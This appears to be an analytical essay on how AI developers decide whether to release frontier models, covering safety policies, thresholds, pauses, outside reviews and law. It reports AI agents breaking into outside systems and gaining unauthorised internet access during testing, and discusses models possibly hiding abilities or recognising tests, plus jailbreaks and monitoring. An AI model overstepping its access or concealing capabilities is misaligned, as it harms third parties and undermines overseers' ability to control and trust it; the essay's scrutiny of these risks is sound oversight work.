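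In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explains that it had the stronger safeguards ready because it started work on them early. Its previous model did not require them, but the company expected that a later model might. Automated filters checked both questions and answers and blocked a narrow class of information about weapons. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls. One required two people to approve access to the model's weights. Another limited how fast data could leave the company's secure systems, so that a thief would need longer to copy the weights, which are a large file, and would be easier to catch. Anthropic added that it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

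Anthropic had also changed its requirements in the weeks before the release. On 31 March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. On 14 May, eight days before the announcement, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against theft of the model weights by employees with access to the systems that handle them. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the company of retreating.

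Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from many people using an unprotected model, and that a trick that defeated the filters was more likely to lead to this than a theft by one of a few employees. That is plausible, and the company recorded both changes in the policy's public changelog. But because it narrowed the requirement days before having to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it could have met the original one.

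### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could search the web, run programs and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), revised that April, set the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons as giving novices meaningful help beyond what tools available in 2021 could provide. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) stated that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could give such help, but would treat it as High anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent was the first OpenAI product classified as High.

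As with Opus 4, the results did not all point the same way:

- On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, the model beat the 63 percent that marked the 80th percentile of experts with doctorates, but not the 80 percent that experts reached by consensus.
- It was the best of OpenAI's models at correcting faulty laboratory instructions, but it scored below the median expert, who got 42 percent.
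- The biosecurity group SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four, whereas OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5.
- Seven outside experts thought it could save trained researchers days of work. They also found wrong details that could set back a partly experienced person by months.

Some of SecureBio's other results were hard to interpret because the product seemed to change during testing. It began answering after one short step instead of a long series of searches, and its scores fell below those of o3.

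OpenAI said it was cautious because its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and a series of seemingly minor improvements could add up to crossing it. With GPT-2 in 2019, by contrast, it had counted a small increase over the previous version in favour of release.

Because OpenAI treated the model as High, it had to show that its safeguards were good enough. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and the model responded safely to 88 percent of a set of difficult prompts written by specialists. A filter checked every conversation for biological content and passed anything it found to a second, more thorough monitor. The filter caught 96 percent of biological material in a sample meant to resemble ordinary traffic, and the monitor caught 84 percent of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult set. OpenAI also planned to ban people who kept making dangerous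 requests.

Testers found weaknesses in early versions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven "universal" attacks, which work on many different requests, and OpenAI fixed them all. Sixteen testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety sent in 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its rules allowed the content. FAR.AI, a research organisation, warned that the monitoring could be a single point of failure, though it found the product more resistant than comparable models.

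OpenAI also ran a trial with people who had scientific training outside biology. They took hour-long quizzes about producing two biological agents, using either ChatGPT agent or only search engines and other ordinary resources. The average score was 50.5 percent with the model and 44.7 percent without it for one agent, and 36.9 percent with the model and 37.8 percent without it for the other. OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect, so the results suggest that the model didn't provide a large benefit, but the trial could have missed a smaller one. The results also can't be compared directly with those of Anthropic's trial, where participants had up to two days and used a model without safeguards.

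OpenAI acknowledged that somebody might still find a new universal attack after the release, but judged that it had reduced the risk enough. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary by the AI Lab Watch project, which follows AI companies' safety practices, noted that OpenAI was for the first time relying on its safeguards to argue that a system was safe. Previously, it could argue that its models were not capable enough to be dangerous.

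As a precaution, OpenAI also treated its next major model, gpt-5-thinking, as High in biology, and it gave the same reason. In August 2026 it was still applying the High classification to new models, by then for cyberattacks as well.

### Adding safeguards instead of waiting

Anthropic and OpenAI both followed the rule "if in doubt, add safeguards and release". Under a stricter rule, "if in doubt, do not release", Opus 4 would have stayed inside the company until tests showed that it was below the threshold, which might never have happened. Anthropic had anticipated that it might go a substantial period without being able to rule out a threshold, even though no test showed that a model was close to it.

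Developers using this rule don't have to settle whether the model is dangerous. They assume it is and ask whether the safeguards would be enough, which is an advantage when the tests are poor. Michael Griffin had made a similar argument for launching STS-121, whose crew could shelter on the space station.

The uncertainty is then about the safeguards. Both companies had strict written policies on these. Anthropic would restrict deployment if it could not show that its safeguards met the standard, and OpenAI required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it released a High model. But neither had a numerical limit for judging whether safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic explained that a pass mark for attack tests would depend on other things, such as how quickly it could detect and fix a successful attack. The people who wanted to release a model therefore still had to show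 that its safeguards were adequate, but the chief executive had wide discretion to decide whether they had.

The rule is also much easier to follow when the safeguards already exist. Anthropic had built its protections in advance, and OpenAI had been working on biological risks for more than a year. Had a model unexpectedly come close to a threshold for which a company had no safeguards ready, the company would have had to wait, withdraw the model or find a temporary measure. The releases of Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent are therefore weak evidence of what either company would do if following the rule meant delaying or withdrawing a model.

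### What OpenAI's rules left to judgement

In the April 2025 revision, which also changed the biological threshold, OpenAI kept three categories for regular testing: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. It removed the grades "low" and "medium", leaving "High" and "Critical". It also stopped grading each model a second time with safeguards on, a method it now called flawed, and began assessing individual safeguards instead. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on specific risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them.

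OpenAI had removed persuasion, the category in its 2023 worked example, from the framework. It argued that persuasion did not meet the new definition of severe harm, which was thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules and misuse investigations.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of another change, a clause that allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the release has happened, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

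The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards achieve less once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. However, the clause ties OpenAI's standards to those of its least careful competitor. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to avoid "a race to the bottom", but a promise to stay above a rival's standards sets no minimum, so several companies could keep such a promise while lowering their standards in turn. The condition about overall risk offers better protection, though OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that condition.

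Anthropic had a similar provision in a footnote to its May 2025 policy. If the company lowered its safeguards because of a competitor, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. It did not promise to remain more protective than the competitor.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) classified passages of OpenAI's rules by the strength of their wording, from allowing an action to demanding it. They found that OpenAI requested some safety measures but demanded none. The chief executive made the final "go/no-go" decisions, as in 2023, and also controlled the resources for the tests. The tests covered parts of only 3 of the 24 risk categories in a catalogue compiled by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

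The finding about the chief executive's power is well supported. The claim that OpenAI demanded nothing is overstated, because OpenAI wrote that High models "must have" sufficient safeguards before deployment and that its board could reverse a decision. Coggins and colleagues discounted the framework partly because it is just a PDF file, but by that standard no voluntary policy could demand anything. They also argued that removing the "medium" grade encouraged OpenAI to deploy medium-grade models, although the 2023 version had already allowed this. Their count of categories is less damaging than it looks, because the framework was meant only for the most severe harms. The remaining weakness is that the directors have to be willing to overrule the chief executive if he accepts a risk that his advisers consider too high.

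### Grok 4 and xAI's numerical limits

In *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) reported on 17 July that Musk's company had released the model that month without the safety documents that other developers were publishing. In a draft framework from February, xAI (2025) had already acknowledged the kind of danger such documents cover, writing that advanced models without safeguards could make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons.

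xAI's finished framework is dated 20 August, more than a month after Nolan's report. In it, xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" to manage risk. The company published its first model card, a summary of a model's safety tests, at about the same time.

xAI's safety framework set unusually definite limits for deployment. The essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quoted two of them. A model had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, and answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" queries.

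A manager could apply these limits as easily as a temperature limit, but meeting them would show very little about safety. A model that lied in 49 percent of the MASK cases would meet the first. The second is stricter, but if each attempt at a forbidden question had an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer. The essay also objected that the honesty limit did not vary with what a model could do or where people used it, and that xAI had not reported whether it met the limit on restricted queries. AI Lab Watch, which republished the essay a week later, added that xAI had not replied.

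xAI issued a new framework at the end of December. xAI now grouped the behaviours it tested into openness to abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and abilities that could serve both good and harmful ends. It kept that grouping in a June 2026 edition, in which xAI (2026) drew some of its terms from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

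## From fixed thresholds to published risk judgements, and gates before internal use, 2026

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, which is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic admitted that ruling out this ability with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

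If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might do harm, and what the company had done to prevent it. Anthropic had already promised a similar report when it launched Opus 4.5, covering sabotage risk for every later model that was clearly more capable. It published the Opus 4.6 report along with the announcement, so the uncertain judgement made little practical difference.

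Anthropic and OpenAI had taken the same precaution with their releases in 2025. Here, a wrong guess would only have meant writing an unnecessary report. The same doubt would have had far more serious consequences under a rule that required Anthropic to stop work. Two weeks later, on 24 February, the company replaced the policy that contained such a rule.

### What Anthropic promises under version 3

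Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause if protections were not ready, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still began with a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless measures kept the risk acceptable.

The version now in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), makes no such unconditional promise. Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

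The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
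| Ability to replace one of the few hundred specialists who could design a new weapon as deadly as COVID-19 or worse | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses, and propose ways for governments to detect such threats early | The same argument, but covering well-funded teams |
| Heavy reliance on models that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
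| Automation or dramatic acceleration of AI research | Log and analyse all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research, test the models' alignment and publish the findings | A strong argument covering attackers backed by leading states, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for the first threshold but declines to guarantee any level of safety for the last. In earlier versions it listed the controls that each future safety level would require, but it came to think such lists were too rigid and now asks for a "strong argument" instead. The company recognises that developers may differ on what makes a good argument, and would prefer outside bodies to judge the arguments.

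Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors and involve "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches their protections.

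Several companies might instead reach that level at about the same time, with at least one of them careless. Neither promise would then apply, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all of its competitors would have strong protections. Anthropic gave this same situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. It could still pause, and wrote that it would "strongly consider" doing so, but it would have to decide at the time, under competitive pressure.

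Anthropic updated the policy four times in under five months. The April updates clarified the research threshold and gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust more powers, and the May update revised the threshold for new weapons. In July, Anthropic changed the research threshold again, along with the rules on what its reports must cover and who may read them.

### The risk report and who approves it

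The main product of the new policy is a risk report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It has to cover:

- which threats the company considered, and how it chose them;
- test results and other evidence about what each model can do and how it behaves;
- the safeguards in place and how effective they are;
- the risk that remains from each threat, and whether Anthropic believes it has crossed any of the thresholds;
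- whether the benefits justify the risk, and why;
- any important departures from the practices described in the previous report.

Anthropic's specialists write the report and their colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or deployment that depends on it can go ahead. The board and the trust normally receive the report after that decision. They have to approve it if the case for proceeding relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

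An engineer at Anthropic who disagrees with management has a better chance of learning what it concluded than the Thiokol engineers had. The company must show the complete report to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to all staff with ordinary clearance. Until July, everyone with that clearance was entitled to the complete report. Anthropic restricted access because some of the evidence was highly sensitive and the workforce was growing.

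The policy is weaker as a gate before internal use. A risk report must cover an unreleased model only if the model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If, between reports, the company decides that a model in internal use meets this standard, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff may therefore already be using the model when outsiders first read about its risks, and the next report evaluates afterwards whether the decision to use it was reasonable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also describes a review before internal deployment, but the policy does not require publication before internal use begins.

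### The dispute over advance commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change. He argued that rigid commitments made years in advance had distorted the company's safety work, and that pausing alone might not reduce the risk.

Anthropic's history gives some support to the first point, since the three-month testing deadline and the sixfold buffer in its first policy both worked badly. Staff who must satisfy an outdated requirement have less time for whatever now matters most. But these were faults in particular rules, and Anthropic had corrected them in 2024 without giving up the promise to stop.

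Karnofsky's second point depends on the kind of danger. Holding back one model does little to stop a criminal who can get the same help from another company. It does more to prevent an accident inside Anthropic, such as a model sabotaging research or breaking into somebody's computers, because that accident can't happen if nobody is running the model. A competitor may still have an accident of its own, but Anthropic's pause would have removed one source of danger. The policy makes the same argument about competitors for both kinds of danger.

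Critics reply that a rule is not a gate if it gives way when it would constrain the company. In a list of complaints about Anthropic in October 2026, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that version 3 of the policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also complained that a separate framework, written by Anthropic to supplement the policy, placed no binding requirements on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the list with a reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

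Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He argued more broadly that a company at the frontier can raise standards for everybody by showing that careful development is possible. He listed measures that had cost Anthropic business, including strong filters against biological misuse and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepted that these were real sacrifices, but thought Anthropic could be better than the alternatives and still not be good enough.

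The sacrifices are good evidence that Anthropic's present management will sometimes put safety before revenue. They don't replace a commitment, which is meant to bind managers even when they would rather not keep it. But a promise to pause that a company would break under pressure falsely reassures outsiders, and under version 3 they at least know not to count on one. GovAI noted that frameworks like Anthropic's had served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so looser terms could also influence what legislators ask of other developers.

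### METR's review of the misalignment claim

In its August risk report, Anthropic claimed that as of July the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Its argument consisted of eight claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could hide, and that severe misalignment affecting everything a model did was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Others concerned milder or more occasional misalignment, and whether monitoring and other safeguards would prevent it from leading to catastrophe.

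METR, which had compared companies' policies in 2025, published its assessment on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Examples omitted from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

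The argument that risk is low because a model's capabilities are limited weakens each time the company builds a more capable model. The low risk in July is therefore poor evidence about the next model, unless the safeguards or the evidence of alignment also improve. A method that might miss a higher risk also cannot work well as a gate, because it could produce much the same result for a safe model and a dangerous one.

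Anthropic itself acknowledged some of these limits in its report, warning that the models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed, might recognise tests more often than it realised, and might change suddenly in their abilities and tendencies as they grew larger. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complained that the company had conceded several objections of this kind without changing its conclusions.

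Jurkovic and colleagues had relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and described their own review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. They expected to work under different terms in future.

A deeper review might not have settled the question. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that there is no agreed method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on alignment tests because training taught it to pass them. She also worried about talk of "auditing" developers when they did not yet make standard claims about risk that an auditor could check. A weather officer at Cape Canaveral can compare an electric-field reading with a limit, while reviewers of a risk report still have to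 decide what to measure.

### The research threshold, met by forecast

In November, Anthropic again faced the threshold that had troubled it in February. Under the current policy, Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress, so that the company achieves in one year what would otherwise take two. For example, if developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and make their methods 3 times as efficient, the combined gain is 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9, or 81 times, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in one year. The doubling counts only if automation plausibly accounts for much of it and continuing the trend seems likely to speed progress up even more.

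Anthropic found this hard to define and revised it in April and July. The July change excluded cases in which overall progress was steady or slowing but would have been far slower without AI, because the threshold was meant to capture progress that feeds on itself. Anthropic made the change a week before 15 July, the date its August report covered. It declared the threshold met four months later, although the timing of the change might have suggested that it was trying to avoid doing so.

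Before that, METR had twice questioned Anthropic's reasoning on this subject. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the first risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

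Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains how close the judgement was. Anthropic had reported in August that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July, but an estimate so close to the threshold cannot establish whether it was.

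Anthropic announced its decision in amendments to the prospectus for its planned share sale. On 2 November it wrote that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November, in the safety document for its newly released Claude Mythos 5.2, it wrote that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. In an amendment the next day, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

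It is reasonable to consider a forecast because the research behind an acceleration in progress is already finished by the time test scores show it. Anthropic admitted in the same filings that it had noticed a past acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

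The decision called for the measures in Anthropic's own plan, such as logging critical development work and having AI search the records for worrying behaviour by staff or models. It did not stop any work. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications. The policy also requires an outside review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important evidence, but Anthropic had not declared any current model highly capable.

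Critics of the new policy can point out that Anthropic reached its most serious research threshold and carried on. Defenders can answer that Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast, before any released model had clearly reached it, and that it might have waited for firmer proof if the declaration had forced it to shut down its research.

### OpenAI's two pauses

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of the development of Astra, an unreleased model, after internal tests showed significant progress in programming and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). According to the newsletter's headline, Astra had crossed OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, reported only preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

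OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. A Critical rating was therefore a reason to interrupt training, even before anyone outside the company could use the model.

The other trigger was an accident in July, when an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agent. The following week, X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* reported that the break-in had surprised officials and that OpenAI had also delayed a model release, citing a safety review. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026) reported that the slowdown announced on 18 August included a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning.

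OpenAI used the slowdown to tighten the security of its research systems, extend its monitoring of models' written reasoning and expand its alignment work. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power required. That is a substantial increase for a company that competes for computing power, so it is better evidence of commitment than a promise in a policy.

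The second pause was broader. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence. OpenAI called that an aspiration and doubted that such arguments could soon be as rigorous for AI as in aviation or nuclear power. Its first guidelines covered technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents.

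When training resumed, the main change was to the training environment. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. This directly addresses the fault that caused the pause, but it does not explain why the model used the access or show whether it would do the same after release, when many customers will want it to be online.

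The 2025 releases had left open whether a company would follow its rules if that meant delay. The two pauses partly answer this, since OpenAI followed its rules and accepted the delay. But each pause lasted only a week or two, and the first came after a break-in at another company that OpenAI could hardly ignore. Following the rules would have been harder if the only reason to pause had been a test result.

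On 30 July, Anthropic reported three similar accidents, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside testing environment was set up wrongly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Cotra reported that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had slowed reinforcement learning to improve safety. All of these incidents happened during testing, so a gate just before public release would have come too late to prevent them.

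### Gates before staff use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out rules for the whole life of a model, which it divides into three stages. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

| Stage | Main danger | What OpenAI does |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The model reaches systems outside its test environment | Trains it in isolation, without live internet access |
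| Use by staff | The model misbehaves while doing real work | Tests its alignment first, then monitors it closely |
| Release | Misuse or misalignment among very many users | Adds safeguards designed for that scale |

The reviews use safety cases, which the company had described as an aspiration seven weeks earlier. A safety case puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, as a contractor's certificate did in NASA's readiness reviews. Thiokol's signed certificate for Challenger shows that a written argument protects people only if its reviewers can find its faults and are willing to refuse approval.

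OpenAI also built a central system that can halt the model output of a running research job within 35 seconds of an order. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the rules, a job also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

A rocket launch has no such option. With AI, a mistaken decision to proceed may be easier to correct, at least while the model is still inside the company. But the 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order. The break-in at Hugging Face took OpenAI by surprise, so the time it takes to notice a problem may matter much more. A halt also cannot undo what a model has already done, such as copying a password or changing a file on another company's computer.

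Google DeepMind had started to review internal deployments earlier. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) announced the third version of its framework. The company was already reviewing a safety case before any external launch of a model that had reached one of its critical capability levels, and it now extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reached the advanced levels for AI research. A model can go on general release only after a corporate governance body judges the safety case adequate, whereas at Anthropic two named officers decide. The new version also added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework.

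OpenAI's internal gate requires a review when a model is about to move to the next stage, which is easy to establish. Google DeepMind must first conclude that the model has reached a certain level of ability in AI research, and Anthropic's experience suggests that this judgement can be subjective and late. Tying the gate to a change of use avoids that problem but requires reviewing many models that turn out to be harmless.

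### The pace of releases

These companies were also releasing models quickly. Artificial Analysis, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), counted Google's release of 18 November as its fourth model in seven weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November to replace its 5.1 models. Both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everybody, while only approved organisations can use Mythos for work in cybersecurity or biology.

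This pace does not show that anyone skipped a check. A minor upgrade may need less testing than a new model, and a company can prepare many tests in advance or run them automatically. Limiting a model to approved customers can also make an early release safer. Schedules did not always take priority, since OpenAI delayed a release and stopped training during the same half-year.

NASA's experience suggests that approving a launch before reviewing the findings from the last one is a better sign of trouble than the number of launches. In January 1986 managers certified Challenger before anyone had inspected the boosters from the previous flight. For AI, the comparable question is whether a company has the findings on one model before it decides about the next. METR's reviews of Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July came out 97 and 113 days later, the second only four days before the release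 of the 5.2 models. Anthropic tested the new models itself, but it had little time to act on METR's published criticism of the methods.

In another sign of strain, Anthropic relaxed its policy on risk reports in July 2026. Reports previously had to take account of very recent changes. They may now describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so that staff don't have to add new developments at short notice. This probably makes the reports more thorough, but readers may learn about a model that the company has already replaced.

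Some people in the industry now think the pace of AI development needs its own rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that Anthropic was planning a policy proposal on pace, separate from the safeguards for any one model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

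## Who outside management can stop a release

At Anthropic and OpenAI, executives decide whether to release a model. Directors, government testers, regulators and courts can have up to four powers over a release: to be informed of it, to advise on it, to delay it and to forbid it. One of these powers may be useless without another. For example, OpenAI's directors had authority over Sam Altman when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India, but nobody told them about the test in time for them to use that authority.

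### Directors and trustees

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors, has all four powers. In September 2024 Altman left the committee, and OpenAI gave it authority to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Its position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the change, agreed terms with OpenAI that place the committee within the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. The committee can order safety measures, including a halt to a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Such a power would have helped Thiokol's engineers in 1986, because nobody had written a limit for the cold joints that worried them.

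The committee's independence is harder to judge. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is a director of the foundation but not of the company. In October 2025, most of the foundation's other directors sat on both boards. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release.

At Anthropic, the board shares this role with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. The directors and trustees can veto a risk report only when executives conclude that AI poses a high risk across the industry but rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic's own models add little to that risk. If executives judge the risk to be low, as they did for misalignment in August 2026, they can proceed without the directors' and trustees' approval. A second opinion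 would be useful in such cases too, since METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of all or part of a risk report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Under Anthropic's policy, a reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in the company, and individual reviewers may not have close personal ties to anyone there. The reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust receive it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The trust can use a review to inform itself and the public, but not to delay a release. For now Anthropic does not have to wait for the reviewers before it goes ahead, though it hopes eventually to complete these reviews before the directors and trustees consider a report.

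Directors can also dismiss a chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been candid with it, but reinstated him within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The dispute shows how hard it can be for directors to use their strongest power, although it was not about whether to release a particular model.

### Government testers and the June executive order

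The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute test models before release if developers let them. Neither can block a release, but they can improve one, as the UK institute did by finding weaknesses in ChatGPT agent. A developer can stop cooperating at any time, and in *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small to assess models systematically.

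On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, to make this testing more regular. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' abilities in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to work with officials to select those partners. The order stated that this part of it did not authorise a mandatory licence or advance clearance for new models. Ten days after the order, the government restricted a new model under a different law.

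### European and state law

The European Union can forbid a model, though it would normally act after release. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale threats to public safety. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. A company that signs the code promises to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. It also sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, normally by the time it releases the model in the EU, but the office does not have to approve the report before the release.

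Since 2 August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can evaluate a model, demand safeguards, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the state information but no power to stop a release. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer breaks its own framework. California can therefore punish a company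 for ignoring its own release gate, but it has less to enforce if the company's framework makes fewer commitments.

In 2025, New York's legislature went further and passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced that ban with duties that are closer to California's and due to take effect in January 2027.

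These laws have already affected what companies publish. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European code. It still bases its own decisions on its Preparedness Framework.

### The Fable 5 directive

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 with restricted access, as it later did with the 5.2 models. Before the launch, the US government, the UK institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

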